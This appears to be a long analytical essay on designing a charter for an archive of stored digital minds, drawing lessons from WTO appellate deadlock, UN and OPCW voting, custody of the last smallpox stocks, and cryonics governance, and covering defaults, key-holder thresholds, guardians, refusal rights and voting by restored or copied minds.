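In 2019, Carlisle and Gruby proposed a model of what a polycentric system needs in order to adapt. As Baldwin and colleagues summarise it, the system needs different kinds of institutions at several levels, with links through which they can discuss problems and learn from each other. It also needs ways to hold decision-makers to account and settle conflicts. Three identical regional archives with no common court would fail most of these conditions despite having multiple centres. The model is a reasonable checklist, but few studies compare enough cases to test it.

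Power is harder to assess with a checklist. According to Baldwin and colleagues, people with money and expertise can set up new rules and forums that suit themselves, while marginal groups struggle to take part at all. They also cite Morrison's 2017 warning that a system can become so complicated that people stop experimenting and leave bad arrangements in place. Some critics of Ostrom's principle on participation similarly argue that a village assembly may exist on paper while local notables or officials make the decisions. An archive with a public register, a court and elected monitors could likewise appear well governed while the company that owned its machines decided which minds were restored.

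McGinnis lists inequality and a bias towards small changes among the typical weaknesses of polycentric systems. But he argues that even a flawed one gives people several ways to seek improvement, and that a truly polycentric system would let oppressed groups escape and govern themselves. He also cites research in American cities that found people were more satisfied with the police under more polycentric arrangements. His argument applies to people in storage only if somebody else seeks improvement or escape on their behalf. The Ostrom Workshop's *PG sustainability and distributed stewardship* summarises a later talk in which he argues that scholars have relied too much on order emerging by itself, and that a system's survival depends on its participants looking after it. Each region would therefore need staff and money for the shared register and court, whose upkeep each would be tempted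 to leave to the others.

### Why there is no standard charter

Ostrom called her list of principles "quite speculative" and declined to say that any of them was necessary. She also insisted that no single set of rules could work everywhere. Rules differed even among four irrigation systems in the same part of Spain. Alicante auctioned its water because it had a large reservoir, while Valencia tied water to the land. In Sri Lanka, officials reorganised the big irrigation schemes several times without winning the farmers' cooperation. An experimental project then turned one large scheme around by organising farmers from the ground up, without a blueprint.

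Fishing villages and canal communities built up their oral histories and court records over generations. An archive of digital minds would start with none, so its first charter will contain mistakes, and the rules for changing the charter may matter more than its original wording. Ostrom separates everyday rules from the deeper rules that govern who may change them, and notes that the deeper rules are usually harder to change. Swiss villages that required unanimity to change their common-property arrangements adapted more slowly to rising wages than villages that did not. A charter could let five of nine holders adjust the monthly number of restorations, since they can correct a mistake the following month, and set a stricter threshold for changes to its membership.

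## Vetoes, vacancies and exits in multilateral institutions

Swiss villages that required unanimity were slow to change their rules, and governments that need unanimous agreement can be deadlocked for decades. In all four cases in the table, one or two governments could stop a decision that many others wanted.

| Decision | Who could block it | What happened meanwhile | Way round |
|---|---|---|---|
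| Appointing members of the World Trade Organization's appeals court | Any member government | The seats stayed empty | Some governments agreed to use arbitrators |
| Action by the UN Security Council | Any of its five permanent members | The Council did nothing | The General Assembly could recommend action |
| Naming whoever used chemical weapons in Syria | Russia, by its Security Council veto | Nobody had the job of naming the attacker | The chemical weapons organisation voted to take it on |
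| Destroying the last smallpox virus | In practice, the two countries that keep it | The virus stayed in storage | None so far |

### An appeals court with no judges

The World Trade Organization (WTO) hears trade disputes between governments. A panel decides each case, and either side can appeal to the Appellate Body, a seven-seat court that needs three members to hear an appeal. Appointments require consensus, so a single government can block them. The US has blocked every appointment since 2017. As members' terms expired, the court shrank, and by 11 December 2019 it had too few members to hear an appeal. All seven seats are now empty. Howse noted in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not reverse the policy, which began under the first Trump administration.

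Most other governments keep asking to fill the vacant seats on the WTO's Appellate Body. The US refused for the 98th time in June 2026 (Kanth, 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). By 24 November it had refused 102 times, and 132 members supported the request (WTO, 2026, *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States*). The US complains that the Appellate Body invented obligations governments had never accepted, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. WTO members can overrule an interpretation by a three-quarters majority but have never done so, which left a dissatisfied government with few milder ways to protest than blocking appointments.

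A government that loses a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO) can suspend the ruling indefinitely by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no judges. A panel's ruling takes effect only when WTO members adopt it, and they cannot adopt it while an appeal is pending. Trade lawyers call this tactic appealing "into the void". Indonesia, for example, used it in December 2022 after losing a case about its ban on nickel ore exports.

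The WTO avoids this kind of deadlock elsewhere in the same procedure. A government can block the first request for a panel, but the second succeeds unless every member opposes it, including the one asking. India blocked China's request for a panel on 22 May 2026, and the panel went ahead a month later when China asked again. A ruling is likewise adopted unless every member opposes it. The WTO's founders introduced this rule because, under the previous system, a government could block a ruling against itself, but they did not extend it to appointments.

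In 2020 the European Union and a group of other WTO members agreed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators. They did not need American consent because they used an arbitration clause already in the WTO's rules. In *EU Statements at the Regular Dispute Settlement Meeting, 23 June 2026* (2026), the European Union urges others to join and announces a separate agreement with Indonesia that allows appeal arbitration in a dispute over palm oil. But participation is voluntary. In November 2026 the US objected to Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the US can block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear the case.

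Changing the appointment rule would also require consensus. The WTO's current reform talks cover the consensus rule and aim for some result at a ministers' meeting in 2028. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) suggests that delegates are mostly continuing the discussion until politics allows real progress.

Regions that share an archive of stored minds could also name arbitrators in case their common court runs out of judges. All the regions should accept the arbitrators in advance, because a region that expects to lose a case has no reason to accept them later.

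### When the alternative can only recommend

The UN Security Council has 15 members. Major decisions need nine votes in favor and no vote against from any of the five permanent members, which are the US, Russia, China, Britain and France. A permanent member can veto a resolution about its own conduct, as Russia did in February 2022 after invading Ukraine. Any amendment to the UN Charter needs ratification by all five, so each can also block any attempt to abolish the veto.

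In 1950, during a Soviet boycott of the Council that lasted several months, the other members authorised the defence of South Korea. The Soviet Union then returned and could veto further action, so in November the General Assembly, in which every UN member has one vote, adopted a procedure called Uniting for Peace. If a veto stops the Council from dealing with a threat to peace, the Assembly can meet within 24 hours and recommend measures, including armed force against an aggressor. Any nine members of the Council can call the meeting, and the veto does not apply to that vote.

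The Assembly can recommend such measures but cannot order them. It used the procedure twice in the autumn of 1956. Britain and France withdrew from the Suez Canal, largely because the US put financial pressure on them, and the Assembly sent a peacekeeping force with Egypt's consent. The Soviet Union ignored the Assembly's call to leave Hungary, and no other power was prepared to force it out. In March 2022 the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia leave Ukraine, but Russia did not withdraw.

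A larger assembly could similarly recommend restoring someone whom an archive's key holders had refused to restore, but without key shares it could not carry out the restoration itself. It could still make the holders explain their decision. Since 2022 the UN General Assembly has held a debate within ten working days of every Security Council veto, and a charter could require a debate on the same deadline after every refusal.

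During the boycott over Korea, the Council decided that an absent permanent member had not cast a veto. A charter could adopt that rule for votes, but if the key is split, a holder who boycotts still withholds a share, just as one who refuses does.

### Outvoting the objectors

In 2015 the Security Council set up a team to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. The team blamed the Syrian government for a nerve gas attack, and a few weeks later, in November 2017, Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) could still establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons in Syria, but had no mandate to say who.

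No country has a veto in the conference of member states of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Members try to reach consensus, and if they fail, the chair delays the vote for 24 hours so they can try again. After that, two-thirds of those voting can decide. In June 2018 members voted 82 to 24 to let the staff identify who was responsible for chemical attacks. Syria refused to admit the team set up to do this, so the team worked from samples, interviews and satellite images. In April 2020 the team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

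Before the vote, the OPCW had taken nearly all its decisions by consensus. Afterwards, Russia and its allies disputed the team's legality, and the next budget, which funded the team, passed by 99 votes to 27. The OPCW's review conferences in 2018 and 2023 ended without an agreed final report. The vote was probably not the only reason, since members had already been quarrelling over Syria for years. The vote still seems to have been worth the damage to consensus, because without it no international inspectors would have had the job of naming the attackers.

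A short delay followed by a vote would suit an archive's routine disputes. It would also give objectors a reason to compromise, because the others could outvote them. But the OPCW could analyse its samples without Russia's help, whereas a region that lost a vote about minds stored only in its own vaults could refuse to release them.

### Forty years of postponing a decision

The world's last known stock of smallpox virus is the closest existing parallel to an archive of stored minds. Two governments keep it, and the World Health Assembly, where the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) make their main decisions, has nominal authority over it.

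Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. WHO's vaccination campaign eliminated it from nature in 1977, but 74 laboratories had reported having samples in a 1975 survey (Tucker 2009, *The Smallpox Destruction Debate*). In 1978 an accident at a laboratory in Birmingham, England, infected two people and killed one. The Assembly then urged laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over, though WHO had no power to check that they did. By the end of 1983 all known stocks were at two sites, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow.

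Supporters of destroying the remaining smallpox virus fear an accident, or theft by a laboratory worker. Opponents reply that other countries may have secret stocks, and that scientists need the live virus to develop treatments. The argument about secret stocks became stronger in 1992, when a defector told the CIA that the Soviet Union had produced tons of the virus as a weapon.

WHO's expert committee discussed destroying the smallpox virus in 1986. It noted that scientists could keep the virus's genes for study by cloning them in bacteria, according to *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections*. The table combines Tucker's account with the Institute of Medicine's *Assessment of Future Scientific Needs for Live Variola Virus* (1999) and later reports.

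| Year | What happened | Date for destruction |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | The expert committee favours destruction once scientists have recorded enough of the virus's DNA | None |
| 1990 | The committee recommends a deadline | End of 1993 |
| 1994 | The committee votes unanimously for destruction, and all but two members want it by 1996 | June 1996 |
| 1996 | The Assembly chooses a later date, which it must reconfirm | June 1999 |
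| 1999 | The Assembly allows three more years of research | End of 2002 |
| 2002 | The Assembly extends the research | None |
| 2007 | The Assembly orders a review | None |
| 2011 | The Assembly puts off setting a date for three years | None |
| 2016 | The Assembly agrees to discuss the matter again in 2019 | None |
| 2024 | The Assembly endorses keeping the virus, with a review by 2029 | None |

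For most of this time, the Assembly's official position was that it would eventually destroy the virus. The World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication* (2002) authorised only its "further, temporary, retention". But setting a date for destruction required everyone's agreement, so opponents could delay it by withholding theirs. In 2006, 46 African states, backed by Jordan, Iran and Thailand, proposed destroying the stocks by June 2010. Tucker reports that the US, Russia and a few others blocked it. In 2011 some developing countries wanted immediate destruction, and the US wanted at least five more years. They settled on three, according to CIDRAP News' *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* (2011).

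In 1999, the US wanted research on live smallpox virus to continue with no end date, but India persuaded the World Health Assembly to require that it stop at the end of 2002 unless members agreed to extend it. For once, a failure to agree would have hurt the side that wanted to keep the virus. After the attacks of September 2001 and the anthrax letters, the Assembly extended the research indefinitely in 2002. Even if the deadline had taken effect, it would have stopped only the research, and someone would still have had to destroy the virus in laboratories that belonged to the US and Russian governments.

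### Choosing the advisers

The expert advice on smallpox also changed. In January 1999, five of the old committee's nine members still wanted the virus destroyed immediately, two wanted it destroyed after a five-year review, and two wanted to keep it indefinitely. Later that year the Assembly created a new Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (variola is the smallpox virus). The new committee has since advised by consensus that WHO should keep the virus, according to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*.

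The choice of members may have contributed to this change. Tucker and Okutani report in *Global Governance of “Contentious” Science* (2004) that the organiser looked for the world's leading specialists in poxviruses, the family that includes smallpox. A five-person subcommittee reviewed research proposals, and two of its members came from the institutions that kept the virus. Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign and sat on the new committee, believed that the US government saw the review process as a way to put off destroying the virus.

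WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019) describes a meeting at which most committee members thought that developing safer vaccines needed no live virus beyond the studies already approved. Members were divided about diagnostic tests, and most still wanted live virus for work on drugs. That work had produced the first smallpox drug, which American regulators approved in 2018. WHO also reports that in 2024 member states credited the research with helping against mpox, a related disease.

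The specialists may well have been right, but people who work on a virus are more likely than most to see a use for it. An archive's advisers could have a similar bias if they all studied stored minds or worked for companies that charged for storage. The archive should include some advisers who gain nothing from keeping the minds switched off.

### Advice the custodians could refuse

In 2002 the advisory committee agreed that the CDC should destroy its hybrids of smallpox and animal viruses, which a British scientist had made decades earlier. It saw no scientific merit in studying them. The US government refused because officials feared that destroying part of the collection would lead to demands to destroy more every year. David Heymann of WHO told Tucker and Okutani that WHO had no way to enforce the advice. He added that the US would not sign on if the Assembly passed a resolution. The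 hybrids were still in storage in 2009.

In 1994 Russia moved its collection of the virus from Moscow to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia, and told WHO only afterwards. In 2008 Vector's director announced that staff had thrown out 200 samples, which he called nonviable duplicates, leaving 691. Nobody from WHO had verified this. Russia had apparently destroyed samples without asking, while the other custodian had kept samples that the committee wanted destroyed. If the custodian of an archive of digital minds discarded "duplicates" in this way, it might delete the only backup made before attackers tampered with someone's mind.

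The custodians also controlled most of the money. The US paid for nearly all the research with live virus at both sites, while the committee had no full-time staff member at WHO. Ownership of the samples is unclear. In a 2007 survey, one of the seven governments that replied said it still owned the samples it had sent to the repositories. The others had given up their rights or had not mentioned them in the paperwork. An archive's deposit agreements should state who may move a copy, delete it or take it elsewhere, and should require outside witnesses for any deletion.

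Tucker expected a confrontation in 2011, when a large majority of the Assembly might vote for destruction and the custodians might refuse. Instead the Assembly compromised, so nobody found out whether Russia and the US would have obeyed. An archive's charter should assume that custodians can ignore a vote. Several custodians under different governments should each hold a complete set of encrypted copies, so that no one of them can stop a restoration by withholding its copies.

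### An inspection after the US left

In January 2026 the US announced that it had completed its withdrawal from WHO. When it joined in 1948, it had reserved the right to leave after giving a year's notice and paying its dues for the current year. Those conditions did not cover the smallpox virus, which the US came to hold under WHO's authority decades later.

WHO inspectors nevertheless visited the CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing that needed immediate correction and asked for a plan for further improvements. So a custodian may accept outside checks even after leaving the organisation that carries them out. One motive, Tucker and Okutani suggest, is that international oversight gave the American and Russian stocks a legitimacy they would otherwise have lacked and reassured governments that feared the two countries might develop weapons. But a single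 visit three months after the withdrawal is weak evidence that the US will admit inspectors in 2028.

The Assembly requires an inspection of each site every two years, but WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* lists none at Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, or at the CDC between May 2019 and May 2022. Inspectors usually come when a laboratory has shut down for annual maintenance, so that they can enter areas that are normally hard to reach. They can check locks, air filters and records, but cannot prove that nobody has taken a sample away. Tucker points out that scientists grow more virus whenever they work with it, and can easily hide a small vial. An archive's inspectors would have the same trouble ruling out secret readable copies.

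### Samples outside the official collections

In June 2014, staff at a US facility found 16 old vials with labels or other signs suggesting smallpox. The US was one of the two countries that the world trusted to keep the virus, and all known samples had supposedly gone to Atlanta or Moscow some thirty years earlier. Tests confirmed that six of the vials contained live virus, including one strain that scientists had not seen before. WHO reports that all 16 vials were destroyed in front of witnesses after the analysis.

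A register can miss samples because people forget them, or because governments may refuse to report them. During the 2011 negotiations, Iran objected to a requirement that every country disclose any smallpox samples it had and what had happened to earlier ones. Seven other countries supported Iran, according to CIDRAP News. An archive of digital minds could offer an amnesty to anyone who handed in a forgotten copy, since it might be the only copy left of someone. The archive would still have to check the copy for tampering.

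Scientists can also recreate a virus without a sample. In 2016 WHO's advisory committee learned that researchers had made horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA. WHO now prohibits attempts to produce live smallpox virus from DNA, and only the two repositories may have more than 20% of the virus's genetic code. WHO relies on countries to put these rules into their own laws or safety guidelines. Tucker noted that WHO could not enforce the 20% limit itself.

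Something similar could happen with an AI system if someone had recorded enough data to reproduce its state exactly. That person could run the system again even if the holders refused to unlock its stored copy. The charter should therefore cover such data as well as stored copies.

### Why the virus is a limited guide

A stored mind matters for its own sake, unlike the smallpox virus, which has no interests. Destroying the virus would not wrong it, and nobody owes it restoration. Those who want to keep it do so because it is useful to people.

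Delay therefore has very different effects on a stored virus and a stored mind. Forty years of indecision about smallpox carried some risk of an accident but also left time to develop vaccines and drugs, and storage was the compromise between destroying the virus and using it freely. Storing a mind indefinitely gives those who oppose restoring it everything they want.

WHO had good reason to reduce the number of laboratories holding smallpox, because the virus could escape from any of them. Encrypted minds can't infect anyone and are useless to a thief without the key, so adding custodians would be less dangerous than adding smallpox laboratories. It would also reduce the kind of power that Russia and the US gained by keeping the only official smallpox stocks.

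The smallpox case is most useful as evidence about institutions. It covers four decades and two powerful custodians, and the pressure to keep postponing a decision did not depend on what was being stored.

### What should happen when nobody decides

Every voting rule has a default outcome when voters fail to agree, even if its drafters never chose one. At the WTO, dispute panels can start work when members disagree, but vacant seats on the Appellate Body stay empty. An archive of digital minds needs several defaults because its decisions carry different risks.

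| If the holders reach no decision on | Suggested default | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a copy | Keep it | Storage costs continue |
| Moving copies out of a failing building | The custodian moves them and reports it | The custodian uses the move to hide a copy |
| Restoring someone who left clear instructions to return | Restore them after a fixed wait | Nobody has noticed tampering |
| Restoring someone who left no instructions | Keep them in storage and vote again each year | They are never restored |
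| Filling an empty seat | The next person on a list takes it | A faction has filled the list with its allies |

The default matters most for people who asked to return, because if restoration requires approval, holders could leave them in storage without defending the decision. Suppose six of nine holders must approve a restoration and only seven survive the catastrophe. Any two of the seven can stop it by refusing or failing to answer. If the charter instead requires restoration on a fixed date unless five holders vote to postpone it, those two cannot stop it. Limiting each postponement to one year would make the objectors defend their position regularly, as India's clause was supposed to do for smallpox research.

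A rule like this still needs a way to unlock the copy. If two of the seven survivors withheld their key shares, the other five would be one share short. A timekeeper with a spare share could supply it, for that copy only, once the date had passed. But reversing the default allows a wrongful restoration to go ahead if holders do nothing because they are busy or have been deceived. The reversed default should therefore apply only when the person's instructions are clear and several regions have independently checked the backup.

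The charter must also protect its defaults from later amendment. India's clause lasted only until the first Assembly that had to decide whether to extend the research. A charter could require more votes to remove a deadline than to grant a single extension.

### Filling seats without a vote

The WTO's empty court shows that a faction can block decisions by preventing replacements, without capturing any holder. Suppose one of nine holders retires each year, gives up their key share and is not replaced. If five shares are needed and each remaining share has the usual 0.7 chance of survival, the risk of lockout rises quickly.

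| Seats still filled | Risk of lockout after a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 9 | 9.9% |
| 8 | 19% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 5 | 83% |

After a fifth retirement the remaining holders could not restore anyone, even if no catastrophe had happened.

A charter should name a replacement for every seat in advance, with a date on which that person takes over. If the body that names replacements fails to do so within, for example, 60 days, a court or a lottery among qualified candidates could make the choice. Letting seat holders stay until somebody replaces them is simpler, but it gives a faction that likes the current holders a reason to block their successors. Each replacement also needs a working key share from the first day.

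Automatic appointments would not have addressed the American complaint that the WTO's court had exceeded its powers. Governments that can't correct a court may look for other ways to disable it, such as withholding money or ignoring its rulings. The charter should give objectors a way to challenge a decision. For example, if two of the three regions agreed that the archive's court had misread the charter, they could overrule its interpretation for future cases without leaving its seats vacant.

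### Leaving with the copies

Drafters should also expect a large member to leave, especially one that can block major decisions, as the US could in MacAskill's proposed AI project. The exit rules should cover what the departing member physically keeps. A year's notice would give the other custodians time to check that they had complete copies of everyone stored in that member's vaults. They should have those copies from the start, though, because a government that leaves in anger may not wait out the notice period.

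A departing region should lose its key shares as well as its votes. The remaining holders can reshare the key without it. The region may still have its encrypted copies, but its old shares alone should be too few to open them. This is another reason to limit how many seats one region holds.

Nobody can force a sovereign government to admit inspectors after it leaves, but the other regions can make cooperation worthwhile. They could offer to keep accepting its restoration records and to share repairs and warnings about tampering as long as it allows inspections.

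## Who speaks for the minds still in storage

People in storage have more at stake in a restoration than anyone else, but they can't vote against it, protest or leave, as governments can when they dislike a multilateral decision. Those who are restored can speak for themselves again, and if they also get a vote, each restoration changes the electorate that decides on the next. Under Ostrom's principle, people should help to change the rules that affect them. People in storage can't yet do this, so they need some substitute for taking part.

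Cryonics organisations already face part of this problem. They freeze people after legal death in the hope that someone can later revive them, and until then a board makes decisions for them. Some patients might return as digital minds. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* surveyed 22 specialists, who thought brain emulation was the revival method most likely to arrive first.

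### Two ways to choose a board

At Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, the existing directors elect new ones. In *Alcor's Self Perpetuating Board*, Merkle (2008) defends this as protection against a takeover, since the fund that pays for patients' care is a tempting target. Directors must be Alcor members, so their own survival may depend on choosing good successors. He adds that letting members elect the board would not obviously help frozen patients, who couldn't vote either.

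A reply published the next month, *Alcor’s self perpetuating board*, objects that members cannot remove a failing board. Some members had a vote under Alcor's original bylaws. Mike Darwin, the former president whose efforts ended that system, later called the change a colossal error that had achieved only "extreme stability". The reply also suggests separating the long-term care of patients from Alcor's daily operations, so that only patient care needs such a cautious board.

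Members of the Cryonics Institute, another American organisation, elect four of its 12 directors each year. Under its by-laws (Cryonics Institute, 2011), voters must have a signed and fully funded agreement to be frozen, and those who pay yearly must wait three years before voting. Each voter has four votes and can give them all to one candidate. If 74 people vote, any 15 of them can be sure of electing a candidate by giving that person all their votes, because the other 59 don't have enough votes to give four rivals 60 each.

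The Cryonics Institute has had trouble getting members to vote. In 2005 it needed 63 of its 188 voting members to take part in a ballot on its by-laws. Exactly 63 did, and they lowered the quorum from a third to a quarter. Three years later 74 of 280 voted, only four more than the new minimum, and in 2011 the Institute proposed lowering the quorum again, to a fifth. Elections can still be competitive, and in one of them three incumbents won re-election and another candidate lost (Cryonics Institute, 2024).

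### Instructions left in advance

A written instruction comes from the person concerned, costs little and avoids relying on a representative who could be bribed. But it may not cover what happens. The specialists in the biostasis survey disagreed about whether brain emulation would be genuine revival, so a patient who wrote only "revive me when you can" would have left the most important question unanswered. Someone may also write an instruction after making their last backup, in which case the restored version won't remember it.

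Custodians may keep the right to depart from members' instructions. Under Alcor's *Cryopreservation Membership Agreement*, the organisation must try to revive a patient once it judges in good faith that the result would be satisfactory and the cost practical. Alcor alone decides whether continued storage has become unaffordable. Its *General Terms and Conditions for Cryopreservation Membership* commit it to good-faith efforts to follow members' choices, but leave it "sole and absolute discretion" over whether to comply. Alcor can also amend the agreement on 30 days' written notice, which patients already frozen cannot act on, and can transfer patients to an organisation with different policies. A charity that may have to store people for a century needs some flexibility, but these terms make members' instructions non-binding. The Cryonics Institute's 2011 proposals deal with voting and set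 no conditions for revival.

A stored person's clear request to return could reduce the number of approvals needed to restore them. In the earlier example, six of nine holders had to approve because a restoration was as likely to be wrong as right, and a wrongful restoration was ten times as bad as a wrongful refusal. If the person's request makes restoration 90% likely to be right, five approvals are enough.

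### Guardians and reserved seats

A guardian, such as a spouse or lawyer, can respond to events that the stored person never imagined. But a husband who has remarried may prefer that his first wife stay in storage, and a devoted husband may try to get her restored before people who have nobody to argue for them.

A charter could require the guardian's consent as well as the holders'. If giving that consent requires a separate key, the guardian's death locks the copy. With a five-of-nine quorum and the usual 0.7 chance of survival for each person, the risk that the copy is locked rises from 9.9% to 37%. Naming three guardians, any one of whom can consent, reduces it to 12%. A purely legal requirement avoids the extra risk, because a court can replace a dead guardian, but five holders could then open the copy without asking the guardian.

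Reserved seats can represent everyone in storage, including people whose friends and relatives have died. Alcor (1997) set up a Patient Care Trust that comes close to this, and made it irrevocable in 1999. Five trustees manage the money for storage and eventual revival. At least three must be related to a patient or have had a close personal relationship with one. All five must have arranged to be frozen themselves, and none may be an Alcor employee or officer. Alcor's board elects them for staggered five-year terms and can remove one early only by a unanimous vote.

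The trustees can refuse to pay an expense, but Alcor decides how to care for patients and when revival is feasible. Merkle also notes that the board could eventually choose all five trustees, so the reserved seats offer limited protection if the board is the problem. If no suitable relative is available, the board and the remaining trustees can unanimously elect a temporary trustee. Only two temporary trustees may serve at once, so at least one of the three reserved seats would stay empty if nobody close to any patient were left. An archive that may wait for centuries could instead draw representatives by lot from people who have backups of their own.

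Suppose three of an archive's nine holders represent the people in storage. With a threshold of five, the other six can approve or refuse a restoration without them. The charter could require at least one of the three to be among the five who approve. This would raise the risk of lockout only from 9.9% to 11%, whereas requiring two would raise it to 25%. Either rule would protect people from a harmful restoration but would not help someone the holders had left in storage. To help that person, the representatives would need the power to propose a restoration and to challenge a refusal in the archive's court.

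### Waking someone to ask

An archive could also restore one person and ask what the others would want. The blog post *Provisionally Preventive Digital Minds Governance* favours preventing the creation of digital minds for now, but allows that a future deliberation about them might need some to exist, either to supply facts or to take part. A restored person could describe what it is like to return and answer questions that no instruction covered.

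Waking a stored mind to ask whether she consents to restoration already restores her, so her answer cannot be a condition of waking her. Once she is running, she may want to continue even if she would have preferred not to start. One person is also a poor sample of a million, and the holders could choose someone likely to agree with them. An operator who didn't like her answer could rewind her and ask again. Bostrom and Shulman warn that experiments on exact copies could reveal a mind's psychological weaknesses, which an attacker could exploit in every copy.

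A fairer method would be to restore perhaps a dozen people, chosen by lot from those who had agreed in advance to be consulted. Each would talk to an independent guardian, answer questions published beforehand, and decide whether to stay awake or return to storage with the new memories saved. Those who stayed could take some of the reserved seats. The group would still consist of volunteers, so it would leave out people who dreaded waking up.

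### The right not to be reloaded

It is hard for a digital person to leave a situation for good if someone else can load another copy of them. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) therefore tentatively suggest considering a right to leave certain conditions permanently, with a ban on reloading copies that objected to being reloaded. This is one of several possible rights for digital people that they list, and they caution that some such rights could make it easier for AI to take over.

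If a person refuses to be restored, a charter would have to settle which of their copies the refusal covers. Suppose a woman objects in July and only her March backup survives. That version never objected, just as Schwitzgebel's restored Shriya never made the promises from the months missing from her backup. But if the refusal covered only copies made after it, an operator could evade it by keeping an older one. A refusal should cover earlier copies too, unless the person said otherwise. The charter should also require a record of what the person refused. Someone who objected to forced work on one company's servers might be glad to live freely on another's.

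No quorum should be able to override a genuine refusal because it thinks the person would enjoy returning or because others need her skills. Even a unanimous vote would show only what the holders want. The holders could still investigate whether somebody forged the refusal or forced her to make it, and leave her in storage while they did. The hardest case is a sincere refusal made in despair or in fear of a danger that has since passed, because the holders can't ask her again without waking her, which is what she refused. People could avoid this by stating in advance whether the holders may wake them once, say after fifty years, to check. Without that permission, the rule would keep some people in storage who would have been glad to return.

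Any five key holders can open any copy, so they may be able to override this veto. If opening a copy also required a separate key, a guardian could block them by withholding that key. Destroying it would make the refusal permanent, but nobody could undo the loss if the refusal turned out to be forged.

A request to return is different because granting it takes other people's electricity and hardware. The holders may have to delay the return because they lack machines, or because they suspect tampering or that another version is already running. Alcor's trust sets a reasonable limit of this kind by paying for revivals only if they don't endanger the care of patients still in storage. But a quorum should not be able to turn a delay into a permanent refusal. Even danger to others may justify only a delay, or a return under restrictions. Bostrom and Shulman suggest preserving early AI systems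 so that they can receive benefits later, when safety no longer requires such tight controls.

### Consent that someone designed

Suppose a company builds 10,000 minds that all leave instructions to be restored first and put back to work. Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent does not reliably protect even an AI as capable as a human adult, because its maker may have engineered the consent. Employers could also copy one unusually compliant mind until the copies formed a huge exploited underclass. Comparing the instructions with an earlier saved state would reveal later tampering, but wouldn't help if the mind had wanted to obey from the beginning.

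Ignoring every designed preference would be unfair too, since an AI may have no other kind. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) leave open whether it is wrong in itself to engineer a mind's preferences to secure its agreement. They compare this to genetically engineering children's dispositions, but note that programmers may have no neutral default to leave in place. A designed mind might also have no suppressed wishes that conflict with the ones it was given.

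If the party that shaped an archived mind would profit from its restoration, an independent guardian should also have to consent, after checking what the mind's life would be like. Bostrom and Shulman advise against making minds that would probably be miserable, even if those minds would be glad to exist, and the same reasoning applies to restoring stored minds.

### When restored people can vote

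Suppose 100 people survive a catastrophe and split 60 to 40 on how to run the archive. They restore 50 people, all of whom side with the minority, and the next vote goes 90 to 60 the other way. Anyone who expected this could have controlled the result by choosing who returned first. The 60 therefore have a reason to restore nobody, or to start with their own supporters.

The change of majority isn't necessarily unjust. If all 150 people could vote before the catastrophe, the 60 were a minority then and gained power only because of who survived. It would be different if someone had manufactured the 50 new voters.

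Shulman and Bostrom explain why copying breaks the rule of one person, one vote. Human populations change slowly, and children don't reliably vote like their parents. Digital minds could multiply as fast as someone could pay for hardware, so a vote could go to whoever bought the most "voting-clones". In the example, one member of the 40 could make 21 copies and win by 61 to 60 without persuading anybody. They argue that if humans could duplicate themselves, societies would change their constitutions to stop people from gaining votes this way, so similar limits on digital minds need not be discriminatory. But their argument is about additional voters, so it gives no reason to disenfranchise someone who has been restored and not copied.

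The table shows how different rules would affect the vote.

| Who votes | Original majority | Original minority |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 survivors | 60 | 40 |
| With 50 restored people who all support the minority | 60 | 90 |
| With 50 restored people who divide evenly | 85 | 65 |
| With 50 restored people who cannot vote yet | 60 | 40 |
| With 50 copies of one minority voter, all sharing her vote | 60 | 40 |

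Drawing lots for the order of return makes it hard for anyone to choose the next majority. To win, the minority needs the support of at least 36 of the 50 people restored. If a large archive is evenly divided, a fair lottery produces that result only about 0.1% of the time. If most of the archive supports the minority, the majority will probably change, as it should. But a pure lottery could make a child's only parent wait behind people with no dependants. A published rule could put parents or surgeons first, though its drafters might choose a category they knew favoured their side.

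Another remedy is to delay votes for restored people until a set share of the archive, such as half, has returned. Nobody would gain an immediate advantage from restoring allies first. Meanwhile, a third of the 150 people in the example would live under laws they couldn't vote on, and the 60 could keep power by stopping just short of half. Each restored person should therefore get a vote within two years, even if restorations have stalled. Until then, the survivors should not be able to change the charter or the order of return.

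Allowing one vote per original person would stop a faction from winning by copying its members. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. The rule would not limit the votes of 50 different people who happened to agree, or stop a company from making thousands of slightly different minds and calling each an original. It could also be unfair to copies that had grown apart. After twenty years, two versions of a woman might have separate families and opposite politics but only half a vote each.

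Sharing one vote among copies also creates a new way to attack an opponent. If someone illegally made 99 copies of her, she would be left with a hundredth of a vote. Letting her keep a full vote and giving the unauthorised copies none would prevent that, but it would disenfranchise 99 people for someone else's crime.
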